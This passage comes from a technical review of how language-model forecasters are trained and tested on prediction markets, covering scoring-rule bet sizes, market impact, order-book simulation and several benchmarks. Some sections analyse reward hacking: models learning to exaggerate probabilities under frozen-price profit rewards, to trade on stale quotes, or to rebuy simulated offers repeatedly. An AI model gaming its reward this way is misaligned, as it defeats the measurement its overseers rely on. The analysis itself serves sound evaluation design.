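profit = Brier improvement + (r − m)² − L.

Other proper scoring rules have their own bet sizes. Gu and colleagues derive them from the curve of an honest forecaster's expected score at each probability. The bet is the slope of this curve at r minus its slope at m. For the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, the curve is r² − r and its slope is 2r − 1, so the bet is 2(r − m).

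If the impact cost is no larger than the squared gap, this rule makes an average profit for any forecaster whose expected Brier score beats the market's. Betting one contract each time doesn't guarantee this. Suppose ten contracts all trade at 50 cents. A forecaster correctly gives one of them a 90% chance, and gives the other nine 52% when the true chance is 45%. Its expected Brier score beats the market's by a total of 0.138 across the ten contracts. With one contract on each, it gains 40 cents on the first on average but loses 5 cents on each of the others, for a net loss of 5 cents. With bets of 2(r − m), it gains about 30 cents on average, because its nine mistaken bets are only 0.04 contracts each.

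Gu and colleagues also prove that, for a given scoring rule, theirs is essentially the only betting rule with this guarantee. The proof matters for events with three or more outcomes, but on a single yes-or-no contract, any bet on the same side as theirs also has the guarantee.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still make a profit because of the squared gap, so the guarantee doesn't hold in reverse. The table shows expected values for a contract priced at 50 cents with a true probability of 60%.

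| Report | Contracts bought | Brier improvement | Squared gap | Profit at a frozen price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | +0.01 | 0.01 | $0.02 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | $0.04 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.16 | $0.08 |
| 100% | 1.0 | −0.15 | 0.25 | $0.10 |

### How market impact cancels the squared gap

In an automated market maker, the formula-driven market from the first section, the impact cost equals the squared gap exactly. Buying s contracts there has an impact cost of ks²/2, where k is the price rise per contract. If k is 50 cents, buying 2(r − m) contracts moves the price from m to r, and the impact cost is

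0.5 × [2(r − m)]²/2 = (r − m)².

The trader keeps only the Brier improvement. In the table's example, an honest report of 60% now earns 1 cent, and a report of 100% loses 15 cents. A slower-moving price changes only the scale. If each contract raises the price by 1 cent, the trader buys 50 times as many contracts, and profit and impact cost both grow 50-fold. Gu and colleagues prove that the cancellation holds for every automated market maker of this kind, as long as the bet size and the market's price formula come from the same scoring rule.

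On an order book, the impact cost depends on the available offers. An order that fits within the best offer has no impact, so a small trader can earn the squared gap in real money. However, this profit is a poor measure of how accurate the forecaster's probabilities are.

### Exaggeration as a training result

Gu and colleagues discuss betting, not training, but their formula also implies what a model would learn if its reward were the profit from these bets at a frozen price. With no impact cost, the expected reward is 2(r − m)(p − m). If the event is more likely than the price implies, this reward keeps rising as the report rises to 100%. If it is less likely, the best report is 0%. The model therefore has to learn only whether the event is more or less likely than the price implies. In the example, reporting 100% earns five times as much as the honest 60%, although its expected Brier score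 of 0.40 is far worse than the market's 0.25.

The simplest repair is to subtract (r − m)² from the reward, which charges the model the impact cost of an automated market maker that starts at the recorded price. This needs no record of the order book, and it makes the honest report the best one again. The reward is then the Brier improvement,

(m − y)² − (r − y)².

As a side effect of the repair, the market's score, (m − y)², cancels out in training methods like GRPO, which compare several answers to the same question and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The market's score is the same for every answer because no answer can change the recorded price or the outcome. The table shows three answers about an event that happened, first with the correct price of 40 cents and then with a price mistakenly recorded as 5 cents.

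| Report | Reward at 40¢ | After subtracting the average | Reward at 5¢ | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.110 | −0.083 | 0.653 | −0.083 |
| 60% | 0.200 | +0.007 | 0.743 | +0.007 |
| 70% | 0.270 | +0.077 | 0.813 | +0.077 |

The mistaken price makes all three forecasts look very good, but the model learns exactly what it would learn from a correct price, or from plain Brier scores like those Turtel and colleagues used. The accuracy of the price therefore makes no difference in this kind of training. The same is true of the log-wealth reward if every answer stakes the full Kelly amount at fair odds, since that reward is also the forecaster's score minus the market's.

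This weakens one of the main arguments for trading rewards, that a forecaster earns nothing by copying the market. If the other answers in the group are less accurate than the market, the copied price's reward of zero is above the group's average, so the training step makes copying more likely.

Without the charge for impact, subtracting the group's average reward doesn't cancel the price. It leaves 2(r − r̄)(y − m), where r̄ is the group's average report. If an event has a true probability of 30% and the market price is 40 cents, training on average pushes the reports down towards 0%. If the archive mistakenly records that price as 5 cents, training on average pushes them up towards 100%.

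### When price errors come back

Even with the repaired reward, price errors matter again if the model controls something besides its probability, most obviously the size of its bet. If the model can multiply its stake by a number it chooses, the market's score is multiplied by a different number in each answer and no longer cancels. For a contract worth 50 cents but recorded at 5 cents, an honest report of 50% has an average reward of about 0.20 per unit of stake, so training favours the largest stake allowed. KellyBench's agents choose their own stakes, so this problem applies to them.

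Choosing when to trade has a similar effect. The recorded price depends on the time of the trade, so a model could learn to trade when quotes tend to be out of date, such as just after a news release. A model that chooses its questions, or can skip some, could learn to look for markets with unreliable prices. A test that fixes the stake, the time and the question prevents all of this.

A recorded price can still influence a forecast if the model sees it in the prompt. A stale price is then misleading evidence, but relying on it doesn't increase the reward, which is still highest for the most accurate probability.

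### AlphaBet compares answers from the same date

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster with this kind of comparison. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searches a dated news archive, reads articles and reports probabilities for a Polymarket event at several dates before it resolves. It produces 16 answers for each question and date. The reward is the negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers, and doesn't use market prices. Training subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's reward, without dividing by the rewards' standard deviation.

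All 16 answers concern the same question on the same date, so the recorded price would be the same for each, and adding the market's Brier score to every reward would not have changed the training.

Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average reward preserves the direction of the expected training step and, for groups of 16, multiplies its length by 15/16. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the probability the model learns to report, as it did for Turtel and colleagues. Suppose a model's reports cluster around 80% for events that happen 80% of the time. A small change in the report alters the Brier score four times as much when the event doesn't happen, so the rewards in those events' groups are four times as spread out, and dividing by the standard deviation shrinks them four times as much. Under the paper's formula for large groups, training would push the reports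 from 80% towards 94%.

The proof assumes that all the answers in a group draw on the same evidence, whereas the real answers came from different searches. The experimental results still agree with the proof. With the division, forecasts became steadily less accurate by both the Brier and the log score, though how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct hardly changed.

AlphaBet trained a model on the outcomes of 1,028 events. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of correct favourites rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. These Brier scores add up the errors on all outcomes of an event, so they are higher than scores for single contracts. The trained model was still much less accurate than the crowd, with a log score 0.40 worse per forecast, compared with 0.73 worse before training. Someone who staked the full Kelly amount on its forecasts,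 at fair odds set by the crowd, would typically lose about a third of the bankroll on each bet.

### The Prophet Arena archive

Gu and colleagues tested their betting rules on forecasts from Prophet Arena, an ongoing test of language models on open prediction-market questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which adds 20 events a day and schedules several forecasts before each one resolves. A search program collects recent news, and every model receives the same articles along with the latest contract prices and trading volumes. By October 2025 the archive had 1,367 resolved events with 72,136 contracts.

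The models make their forecasts before the outcomes occur, so they can't have memorised the results, whereas a model in KellyBench might have. They see the market price, but a model that copies it places no bet.

Gu and colleagues used a later and larger collection, with 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. Some of the 18 are the same model with different prompts, distinguished by a letter after the name. They simulated trades at recorded bids and asks, so the results account for the spread, but not for any effect the orders would have had on the price. The table gives results for six of the models with Brier-sized bets, as percentages of the money spent.

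| Model | From accuracy | From the squared gap | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −26.3% | +32.2% | +5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0% | +64.8% | −0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4% | +45.6% | −6.8% |

Ten of the 18 models made a profit, but only five were more accurate than the market. Even for those five, the squared gap contributed more to profit than accuracy did. Trading against an automated market maker would have eliminated the squared gap's contribution, leaving Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) with a profit of 11.7% and GPT-5.5 (B) with a loss of 15.4%.

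GPT-5.5 (B) is the clearest case of a profit without better accuracy. The 95% range for its return runs from 2.3% to 33.3%, so its profit was probably not just luck. The evidence that it was less accurate than the market is weaker, because the range for the accuracy column barely excludes zero and the range for its average score difference, not weighted by money spent, includes zero. With two other prompts, GPT-5.5 returned 7.3% and −0.2%. The general pattern is more convincing than this one result because the squared gap also outweighed an accuracy deficit in four other models.

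Gu and colleagues also created artificial forecasters with identical Brier scores but different patterns of disagreement with the market. When all of them were less accurate than the market by the same amount, Brier-sized bets lost between 30.4% and 76.8% of the money spent. Profit in this simulation therefore depends heavily on how a forecaster disagrees with the market, not just on its accuracy.

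### Other ways to size the bets

The archive study compared the Brier-sized bets with several simpler rules. For Claude Fable 5, which returned 29.0% with Brier-sized bets, the differences that Gu and colleagues report imply the following returns:

- 12.2% from splitting a fixed budget in proportion to a Kelly-style ratio, (r − m)/(1 − m)
- 2.2% from equal bets on every contract
- −4.6% from betting more where the gap was smaller
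- −19.3% from one bet per event, on the contract with the largest gap

The Brier rule had a clear advantage for the five models that were more accurate than the market. For most of the others, its advantage over equal bets or the Kelly-style split was too small to distinguish from chance.

Full Kelly staking, which reinvests the whole bankroll after each bet, lost everything for 17 of the 18 models. For the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, it returned about 1,250%, with a 95% range that extends beyond 200 million percent. Gu and colleagues blame the losses on overconfident forecasts, which make Kelly stakes far too large.

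The paper's formula may be part of the problem. Kelly's rule never stakes more than the whole bankroll on one contract, yet the simulation allowed borrowing for stakes above 100%. The printed formula, |r − m|/(1 − m), is correct for buying Yes, but for buying No the divisor should be m. If a contract trades at 90 cents (m = 0.9) and the forecaster says 70% (r = 0.7), Kelly's rule puts 22% of the bankroll on No, while the printed formula puts 200% on it. If the simulation used the formula as printed, its results are weak evidence about Kelly staking.

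### A 1,900% return on rain in Dallas

Bets that grow with the gap between forecast and price also give more weight to bad prices. One example in the paper is a Kalshi contract on whether Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026. On January 25, Yes cost 98 cents and No cost 5. Gemini 3 put the probability at 22%, since less than half an inch had fallen by January 23 and the weather forecast was for at most 0.8 inches more. Its reasoning also cited the market's higher probability for more than three inches than for more than two, which is impossible. The total stayed below two inches, and the simulated bet on No returned 1,900%.

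The forecast was good, but Gu and colleagues suggest that thin trading or slow updates may explain the inconsistent prices. The 5-cent offer may have been real, but the simulation doesn't show how many contracts anyone could have bought at that price.

In the paper's example, the bet equals the gap, without the factor of 2, so the trade was for 0.76 contracts and gained 72 cents. Under the same rule, a trade with a correctly judged edge of 10 points gains 1 cent on average. The single odd quote therefore earned as much as 72 of these trades would on average. If every bet were one contract, it would have earned as much as about ten.

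### Twenty-six days on Kalshi

Gu and colleagues then had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours the program updated its forecasts and placed orders at the current ask. Orders that hadn't filled by the next round expired. The account ended at $360.67, a gain of 80%. Fees came to $26.31, or about 1 cent per contract traded.

The program placed 396 orders, of which 236 filled. A simulation that assumes every order fills would have counted the other 160 as trades. It would overstate the program's profit if the program missed its best trades because other traders read the same news and bought first, and understate it if the missed trades were mostly bad.

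Even when an order fills, its price can differ slightly from the simulated one, as one trade shows. The contract was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. Gemini 3 cut its estimate from about 77% to 31% after identifying that the order in the news dated from April 18, the day before the period began. Yes was on offer at 66 cents, so a simulation that subtracted this price from $1 would have bought No at 34 cents. The program paid 37 cents and still made $19.23 on the contract, about 12% of the account's total gain.

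A few trades produced most of the profit. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its volatility, was 3.35, with a 90% range from 0.90 to 6.12. The result is encouraging, but 26 days is too short to say much about the program's long-run return.

The live test also differs from the archive study in more than the use of real money:

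- It used one model, and skipped types of question on which language models do badly.
- It adjusted its holdings as prices changed, so it could profit by selling before the event resolved. The archive bets ran to resolution.
- Its 80% is a return on starting capital, which the program reused many times. The archive figures are returns on all the money spent.

The test shows that a small account can make money with this approach despite spreads, fees and missed orders. It can't measure how much the archive returns would shrink in a real market, and orders worth a few dollars provide almost no evidence about the market impact of larger ones.

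### Prediction Arena's real and simulated accounts

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models $10,000 accounts, some with real money and some with simulated money, to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. At first sight, the simulated accounts on Kalshi did far better.

| | Real money, six models | Simulated money, four newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | −30.8% to −16.0% in 57 days | −4.1% to +1.2% in 3 days |
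| Polymarket | −2.7% to 0.0% in 28 days | −10.1% to +6.0% in 3 days |

But no model traded with both real and simulated money, and most of the difference on Kalshi comes from the different lengths of the trading periods. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.9% of its real money in 57 days, or about 1.6% every three days. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 0.1% of its simulated money in three days. Zhang and colleagues say chance could produce differences of 5% over three days, and they warn against comparing the two groups.

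The choice of exchange seems to have mattered more. With real money, the same six models lost heavily on Kalshi but only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, though one made no trades on Polymarket and the test there was half as long. The models could search all of Polymarket but had to choose from a fixed list of markets on Kalshi, where weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions.

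In the study, the exchanges often rejected orders from the models trading real money because nobody was offering contracts at the requested price, while every simulated order went through. The models also received prices from the start of each trading round, so a price could be out of date by the time a model acted on it. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how much the rejections changed the returns.

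Measuring that effect requires running the same decisions under different assumptions about execution. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) does this in an artificial market, keeping price movements and the timing of decisions the same and changing only how orders fill. It points out that many tests of language-model traders assume every order fills completely at the closing price, and rarely check whether their rankings depend on this. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) argues that tests on prediction markets should likewise model execution and trading costs instead of assuming trades at the midpoint. Doing so requires a record of the quotes at the time of each order.

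## Simulations that record the whole order book

Three systems from early 2026 save the number of contracts on offer at each price and fill simulated orders from those offers. Most contracts for sale in a prediction market cost more than the lowest asking price. In Dubach's Polymarket data, the best bid and ask together held a median of 13.6% of the contracts at the ten best price levels. A large order therefore fills at several prices, as in the 500-contract example, and sometimes there is almost nothing to buy.

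### FutureSearch's half-filled portfolio

In *From Forecasts to a Portfolio*, FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, describes a simulated $100,000 portfolio of Kalshi contracts from February 26, 2026. The company first produced forecasts for 153 markets. According to a companion page, its program picks heavily traded markets and skips sports, cryptocurrencies and questions on which insiders may know the answer. Language models research each question from six angles. One run of Google's Gemini and two of Anthropic's Claude Opus then each give a probability, and the forecast is the median of the three.

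Another program turns the forecasts into simulated trades:

1. It retrieves the current order book for each market.
2. It keeps the markets where the forecast differs from the price by at least 2 percentage points and the expected annual return is high enough.
3. It divides the $100,000 equally among them.
4. In each market it buys the cheapest contracts, then more expensive ones, until it reaches its target or the next price leaves too little edge.

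Traders call the last step walking the book.

The program found 24 markets worth trading, so the target was $4,167 in each. It reached the target in only 8 of them and spent about $50,000 in total. FutureSearch reports an average fill of about 43%, but with equal targets the amounts it lists imply 50%.

### The SpaceX contract

The forecast differed most from the market on whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches in February 2026. The price was 6 cents and the forecast was 45%, an edge of 39 points. The program could have paid up to 43 cents and still kept its minimum edge, but the order book was nearly empty, so the program could spend only $60.

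A simulation that ignored depth would have spent the full $4,167 on 69,450 contracts at 6 cents. The table shows the expected profits at the listed prices if all of FutureSearch's forecasts are correct.

| | Full target in every market | Amounts actually on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $100,000 | $50,059 |
| Expected profit from SpaceX | $27,100 | $390 at most |
| Expected profit from the other 23 markets | $27,100 | $15,000 |

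Depth limits cut the SpaceX bet's share of the portfolio's expected profit from half to less than 3%. Without them, the simulation would include a bet that nobody could have made. Betting the same dollar amount in each market makes the problem worse, because $4,167 buys far more contracts at 6 cents than at 60. With one contract in each market, SpaceX's share would be 12%.

The edge may have been a mistake. Only two days of February were left, so most of the launches that counted had already happened, and FutureSearch's forecaster is supposed to skip markets that resolve within 10 days. The order book was also almost empty, which makes the 6-cent price weak evidence of what traders believed. The depth limit kept the bet small whether the forecast or the price was wrong, but it doesn't reduce every bet on a large disagreement. The next largest edge was 31 points, on whether the US would take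 control of any part of Greenland, and that bet stayed at its full $4,167.

Depth limits don't spread the risk either. Four positions, which took 31% of the money spent, would all benefit if Jasmine Crockett beat James Talarico in the Democratic primary for a Texas Senate seat. The portfolio's profit or loss would therefore depend heavily on one primary, which makes it a weaker measure of the forecaster's skill. FutureSearch planned to rerun the forecasts weekly and hoped for a clear result within a month or two, but in July 2026 its page still showed only the February positions and no returns.

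### PolyBench spends a fixed budget

In *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) tested seven language models on Polymarket questions and waited for the outcomes. They collected snapshots of 38,666 markets between February 6 and 12, 2026. Each snapshot was meant to combine the order book with recent news articles, but only 19,012 contain an order book. The test uses the 5,097 markets that had an order book and news and had since resolved.

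Each model sees the question, the quotes, the news and the date of the snapshot. It can skip the market, or it can pick an outcome and state its confidence between 0 and 1. The test discards any trade with a confidence below 0.6. The budget for each remaining trade is the confidence multiplied by a fixed lot size, and the simulation spends it on the cheapest shares first.

For example, a model with a confidence of 0.8 and a lot size of $10 has $8 to spend. If sellers are offering 10 shares at 40 cents and 20 at 50 cents, it buys all 10 shares at 40 cents and 8 at 50 cents. It gains $10 if it is right and loses $8 if it is wrong. PolyBench's main measure, the Confidence-Weighted Return, is a model's total profit divided by the total money it spent.

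The budget depends on the model's confidence but not on the price. A model that is 90% sure of a favourite at 95 cents gets a larger budget than one that is 70% sure of a contract at 40 cents, even though buying the favourite loses 5 cents a share on average if the model's estimate is right.

| Model | Correct picks | Confidence-Weighted Return | Sharpe ratio per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | 62.1% | +17.6% | 0.02 |
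| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 75.0% | +6.2% | 0.01 |
| Trinity-Large (Arcee AI) | 42.7% | −9.2% | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast (xAI) | 59.1% | −12.1% | −0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 58.0% | −17.8% | −0.22 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% | −0.22 |

Only two models made money, and luck could easily explain both profits. MiMo-V2-Flash's Sharpe ratio of 0.02 over about 5,100 trades puts its average return 1.4 standard errors above zero, and Gemini-3-Flash's is only 0.7 above. Those figures assume that the models traded in every market and outcomes were independent, so the real evidence is weaker. The biggest jumps in the models' returns came from a few winning bets that each returned more than 1,000%, which is possible only if the contract cost less than about 9 cents. The bottom three models' losses are much harder to explain by chance.

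All seven models did better with confidence-based budgets than with equal ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models can identify, to some extent, which of their forecasts are right. But a model could get the same improvement by being more confident about favourites, if its bets on unlikely outcomes lose a larger share of the money staked.

Gemini-3-Flash and MiMo-V2-Flash kept most of their returns with lots of up to $100, but both did much worse at $1,000. Part of this decline probably comes from the fill rule, which, as described, has no maximum price. A model with a confidence of 0.7 will therefore keep buying at 85 cents until its budget runs out. A price limit like FutureSearch's would avoid those purchases. Cheng and colleagues stopped at $1,000 because they had saved only the five best price levels. In Dubach's data, the five best levels hold roughly half of the contracts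 at the ten best.

### Prices and news from the same moment

Saving the order book and the news together stops a model from buying at a price older than the news it has read. It also keeps later articles out, since the models can't search the web. Because every model gets the same evidence and offers, an early or late snapshot doesn't favour one over another.

The snapshots don't protect against contamination from training data, so PolyBench is contamination-proof, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, only for models whose training data ended before the events. They believe this was true of all seven models.

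The choice of markets could also inflate returns. PolyBench doesn't list among its conditions Turtel and colleagues' rule that a question's scheduled closing date must have passed, so the test may include long-dated contracts that resolved early because the event had happened. If many did, cheap Yes shares will have won too often, which matters because cheap shares produced the largest gains.

### PredictionMarketBench replays every change

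In FutureSearch's portfolio and PolyBench, the forecaster trades at a single moment. *PredictionMarketBench* replays a day and a half or more of a market, so an agent also chooses when and how to trade. Its first release covers four Kalshi events from January 2026: a Bitcoin price, New York's high temperature, a college football contest and a professional football game. Together they include 33 contracts, about 379,000 order-book snapshots and about 297,000 trades.

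The replay goes through these records in chronological order. At fixed intervals, every five minutes in the published runs, it pauses to let the agent look at the book and place orders. An immediate order takes the offers available at that moment. A resting order waits at the agent's chosen price, behind the contracts already displayed there. If an agent bids for 10 contracts at 40 cents and 100 are ahead of it, recorded sales of 105 contracts at that price would fill 5 of its 10. When the event resolves, any contracts the agent still holds pay out.

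Immediate orders have higher fees than resting orders. At a price of p, the fee per contract is 7% of p(1 − p) for an immediate order and 1.75% of p(1 − p) for a resting order. At 50 cents, the fee is 1.75 cents for an immediate order and 0.44 cents for a resting order.

The choice of order can matter almost as much as the forecast. If the bid is 49 cents and the ask is 51, buying at once costs 52.75 cents including fees, while a resting order that fills at the bid costs 49.44. This 3.3-cent difference is close to the 4.1-cent profit per share in Turtel and colleagues' test. In practice the advantage is smaller, because some resting orders never fill and others often fill against better-informed traders.

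When a simulation records the whole order book, the score again depends a good deal on execution skill. An agent can profit from setting prices well, waiting, or noticing a pattern in the quotes. It still gains nothing by being fast, since the replay doesn't advance while the agent thinks.

The published results come from three simple agents, each with $1,000 per event.

| Agent | Total profit | Contracts traded | Profit per contract |
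|---|---|---|---|
| Bollinger Bands | +$66.68 | 714 | +9.3¢ |
| Random trades | −$5.13 | 83 | −6.2¢ |
| gpt-4.1-nano | −$110.62 | 2,077 | −5.3¢ |

Bollinger Bands is a standard trading rule that buys when the price falls unusually far below its recent average and sells when it rises unusually far above it. The rule uses no information about Bitcoin, weather or football, yet it was the only agent to make money. This is weak evidence for the rule because $64.10 of the profit came from the Bitcoin event.

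The language model, a small one from OpenAI, lost by far the most in total, mainly because it traded so much. It lost slightly less per contract than the random trader. *PredictionMarketBench* also has a mode in which every order must trade immediately. Running the same agents in both modes would show how much of their profit depends on resting orders, but the published results don't include that comparison.

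### Places in the queue

Simulating a resting order requires knowing its place in the queue, but most saved order books give only the total number of contracts at each price, not the individual orders. Suppose an agent's order is waiting behind 300 contracts, others join behind it, and someone then cancels an order for 100. The agent moves up if the cancelled order was ahead of it and keeps its place if the cancelled order was behind, but the recorded total falls by 100 either way.

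Danait, Zamora and Boier (2026), in *Same Book, Different Fills*, used 2025 data on two Tokyo stocks to measure the effect of assumptions about which orders people had cancelled. They changed only that assumption and kept the recorded totals and trades the same. Assuming that the oldest orders were cancelled first, rather than the newest, raised the completion rate of resting orders by 8.0 percentage points for one stock and 7.4 points for the other. Immediate orders were unaffected.

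If the effect were similar on Kalshi, and each missed fill cost the 3.3 cents from the example above, the average cost would change by about a quarter of a cent per contract. That is small compared with most errors in this field, but it could change the ranking of agents that rely on resting orders and have similar scores.

### Offers that would have disappeared

A large order sent at the moment of the snapshot would have taken the displayed offers before their owners could react, but a forecaster needs time to think. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that traders can revise or cancel their quotes when news arrives, so prices can move without any trades. If a model spends ten minutes on a question, the most mispriced offers will probably be gone. PolyBench still fills its order from the saved book. FutureSearch retrieves the book after the forecasts are ready,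 so the delay is much shorter.

On Polymarket, a matched order can still fail, because a trader can make it invalid before it settles on the blockchain. Chen, Long and Su (2026), in *Ghost-Filled Orders*, examined 1.8 million failed settlement transactions from August 2025 to May 2026, a period that includes PolyBench's week. Some failures were accidental, but in markets where timing mattered, the failures overwhelmingly saved the order's owner from a loss. A simulation would record these failed orders as completed trades, often with a profit for the buyer. The count doesn't give the proportion of displayed offers that would have failed, so the effect on PolyBench's returns could range from negligible to serious.

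### Contracts that the book does not show

A saved book can also understate what a trader could have bought, because Kalshi lets traders ask market makers for private quotes that never appear in the public book. Malpani, in *Mapping Kalshi's RFQ Layer*, reports that nobody offered quotes on the non-sports markets tested, so private quotes would probably have made little difference to FutureSearch's portfolio, which contains no sports markets.

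New sellers are probably more important. FutureSearch's program took whatever was on offer at one moment, but a patient buyer could have posted a bid for the SpaceX contract and waited for new sellers. So $60 was the most anyone could spend at once, but a buyer who waited might have spent more before the end of the month. Sellers might also have raised their prices after seeing the earlier purchases, and the record can't show how they would have responded to an order that nobody placed.

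Some simulations fill this gap with an assumption. In *RL-Exec* (2025), which trains a program to sell Bitcoin, each simulated sale uses up the recorded orders one price level at a time. The simulation then lowers the price further according to the size of the sale, and this effect fades as the book recovers. This is more realistic than instant recovery, but the result depends on assumptions about how strong the effect is and how quickly it fades.

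### Buying the same contracts again

The simplest simulations put the contracts back on sale after each trade. Danait and colleagues fill an immediate order from a copy of the book and then discard the copy, so the later record is unchanged. Resting orders have a similar problem. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) adds each simulated fill to the day's trading volume, although a real one would have replaced someone else's trade. The paper calls this assumption mild when the simulated orders make up 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%.

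If a simulation doesn't remove the contracts an agent buys, the agent can get around depth limits by placing many small orders. Suppose 50 contracts are on offer at 30 cents and are worth 40. A real trader can expect to make $5 from them. If the offer stays in the record for an hour, an agent in such a simulation can buy all 50 every five minutes and expect to make $60. In *PredictionMarketBench*, only recorded events change the state of the market, so it may have this flaw. It would hardly affect the published runs, because the language model's orders averaged about three contracts.

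A simulation can let different forecasters buy from the same recorded book and still compare them fairly. Each of PolyBench's returns estimates what one model could have earned alone. Someone running all seven models could not have earned the combined profit, because the models would have competed for the same shares. A trader could earn PolyBench's annualized returns, such as 4,067% for MiMo-V2-Flash, only by finding equally good offers, with equal depth, all year.

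Training reuses the same offers far more often. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained programs on five-minute Polymarket contracts on the price of Bitcoin. Sixty-four simulations ran at once, all drawing random stretches from the same 640 recordings. The planned training was 12,800 episodes, an average of 20 per recording. Every episode starts from the original record, so one unusually good offer can reward the program each time that stretch comes up, while in a live market it would pay only once. Lejmi tested the programs on recordings from a later day, where remembering such an offer doesn't help, and none had a positive average result.

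A simulation can stop the repeated purchases by removing what the agent has bought until the record shows new offers. The other traders would still not react to the agent's trades, a limitation that *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) notes about replays in general. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) estimated the cost of that reaction by running a fast trading strategy with and without the effect of its own trades on prices. The cost grew with the strategy's total position and was roughly the same for small and large orders. A simulation that leaves out these reactions therefore needs to limit the total position in each contract as well as the size of each order.

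## ForecastGym: trades scored against frozen prices and frozen evidence

Cheng and colleagues saved news articles with each order book in PolyBench, but their models couldn't search for anything else. A forecaster that does search is harder to test on saved prices, because a search run today can return pages published after the price was saved. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoid this by running the searches while the questions are still open and saving the results.

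The first release has 150 yes-or-no questions, 104 from Kalshi and 46 from Polymarket, collected over two weeks from September 14, 2026. Every two days, a program sent the same initial queries about each open question to four commercial search services: Tavily, Exa, Parallel and Serper, which returns Google's results. The program stopped collecting evidence on each question before the event itself. Tao and colleagues call the evidence collected on one question at one time a state. The release has 614 states, with about 131,000 search results in total.

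Once the outcomes were known, language models went through each question's states in order and gave a probability at each one. The four main models were released before the questions opened, so their training data can't include the outcomes, though the training data of KellyBench's models might. The replay hides search results that show the question's own market price. A model can't run new searches, so its evidence depends on which queries the program sent.

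### Four rules for the simulated trades

There are two trading tests. In the "blind" test, the model doesn't see the price, and the simulation buys $1 of the side it favours whenever its forecast is more than 5 points from the market's. In the other, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, sees the quotes and its own position and decides whether to buy, hold or sell. Both tests have the same trading costs and limits:

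- A buyer pays the recorded price plus half the quoted spread, and a seller gets the price minus half the spread. This stops models from trading at a midpoint that nobody offers. The charge is capped at 10 cents.
- Every trade incurs Kalshi's fee for immediate orders, which is 1.75 cents per contract at a price of 50 cents.
- A model can stake at most $1 per state, so its order will usually fit within the best offer.
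- Nobody can buy a contract priced below 5 cents, because one lucky purchase at 1 cent could decide the total.

The last rule matters because each trade stakes a fixed $1. At 1 cent per contract, $1 buys 100 contracts, and a win gains $99 before fees. One model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made 231 blind trades, so one such win would have raised its average profit by about 43 cents per dollar staked. At 5 cents, a win gains $19 before fees and would have raised the average by about 8 cents.

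The cap on the spread favours the trader in wide markets. If the bid is 30 cents and the ask is 70, a real buyer pays 70, but a simulated buyer pays 60, which is the midpoint of 50 plus the capped 10. If the cap applies to the whole spread rather than half of it, the simulated buyer pays only 55.

Adding half the spread gives the ask only if the recorded price is a midpoint, as it was in 216 states. In the others, the recorded price was probably the last trade. In the first section's example, with a bid of 38 cents, an ask of 46 and a last trade at 40, the simulated buyer would pay 44 cents, 2 cents less than the ask.

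Ignoring fee rounding matters much less. Under an older fee schedule filed with its US regulator, Kalshi rounded fees up to the next cent, which added less than a cent to a $1 order. Kalshi now rounds more finely and refunds most of the excess.

The blind rule can also make the trader pay more for a contract than it is worth according to the forecast. Suppose the recorded price is 50 cents, the charge for the spread is 10 cents and the forecast is 56%. The 6-point gap triggers a purchase that costs almost 62 cents with the fee, but the contract is worth only 56 cents at the forecast probability. A better rule would compare the forecast with the full cost of the trade.

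### Losses about the size of the trading costs

The table gives the average profit in the blind test, in cents per dollar staked, with 95% intervals. Tao and colleagues calculated it both for selling at the next state and for holding until the question resolved.

| Model | Trades | Sold at the next state | Held to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 231 | −13.8 (−23.4 to −2.5) | −5.7 (−28.7 to 19.1) |
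| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 278 | −12.4 (−20.7 to −3.6) | −3.7 (−23.7 to 18.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 214 | −12.7 (−23.2 to −0.4) | −3.8 (−28.4 to 25.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 224 | −10.9 (−20.8 to 0.8) | −5.4 (−28.1 to 20.4) |

When Gemini saw the quotes and chose its own trades, it lost 5.4 cents per dollar over 177 trades, a loss that was not significantly different from zero.

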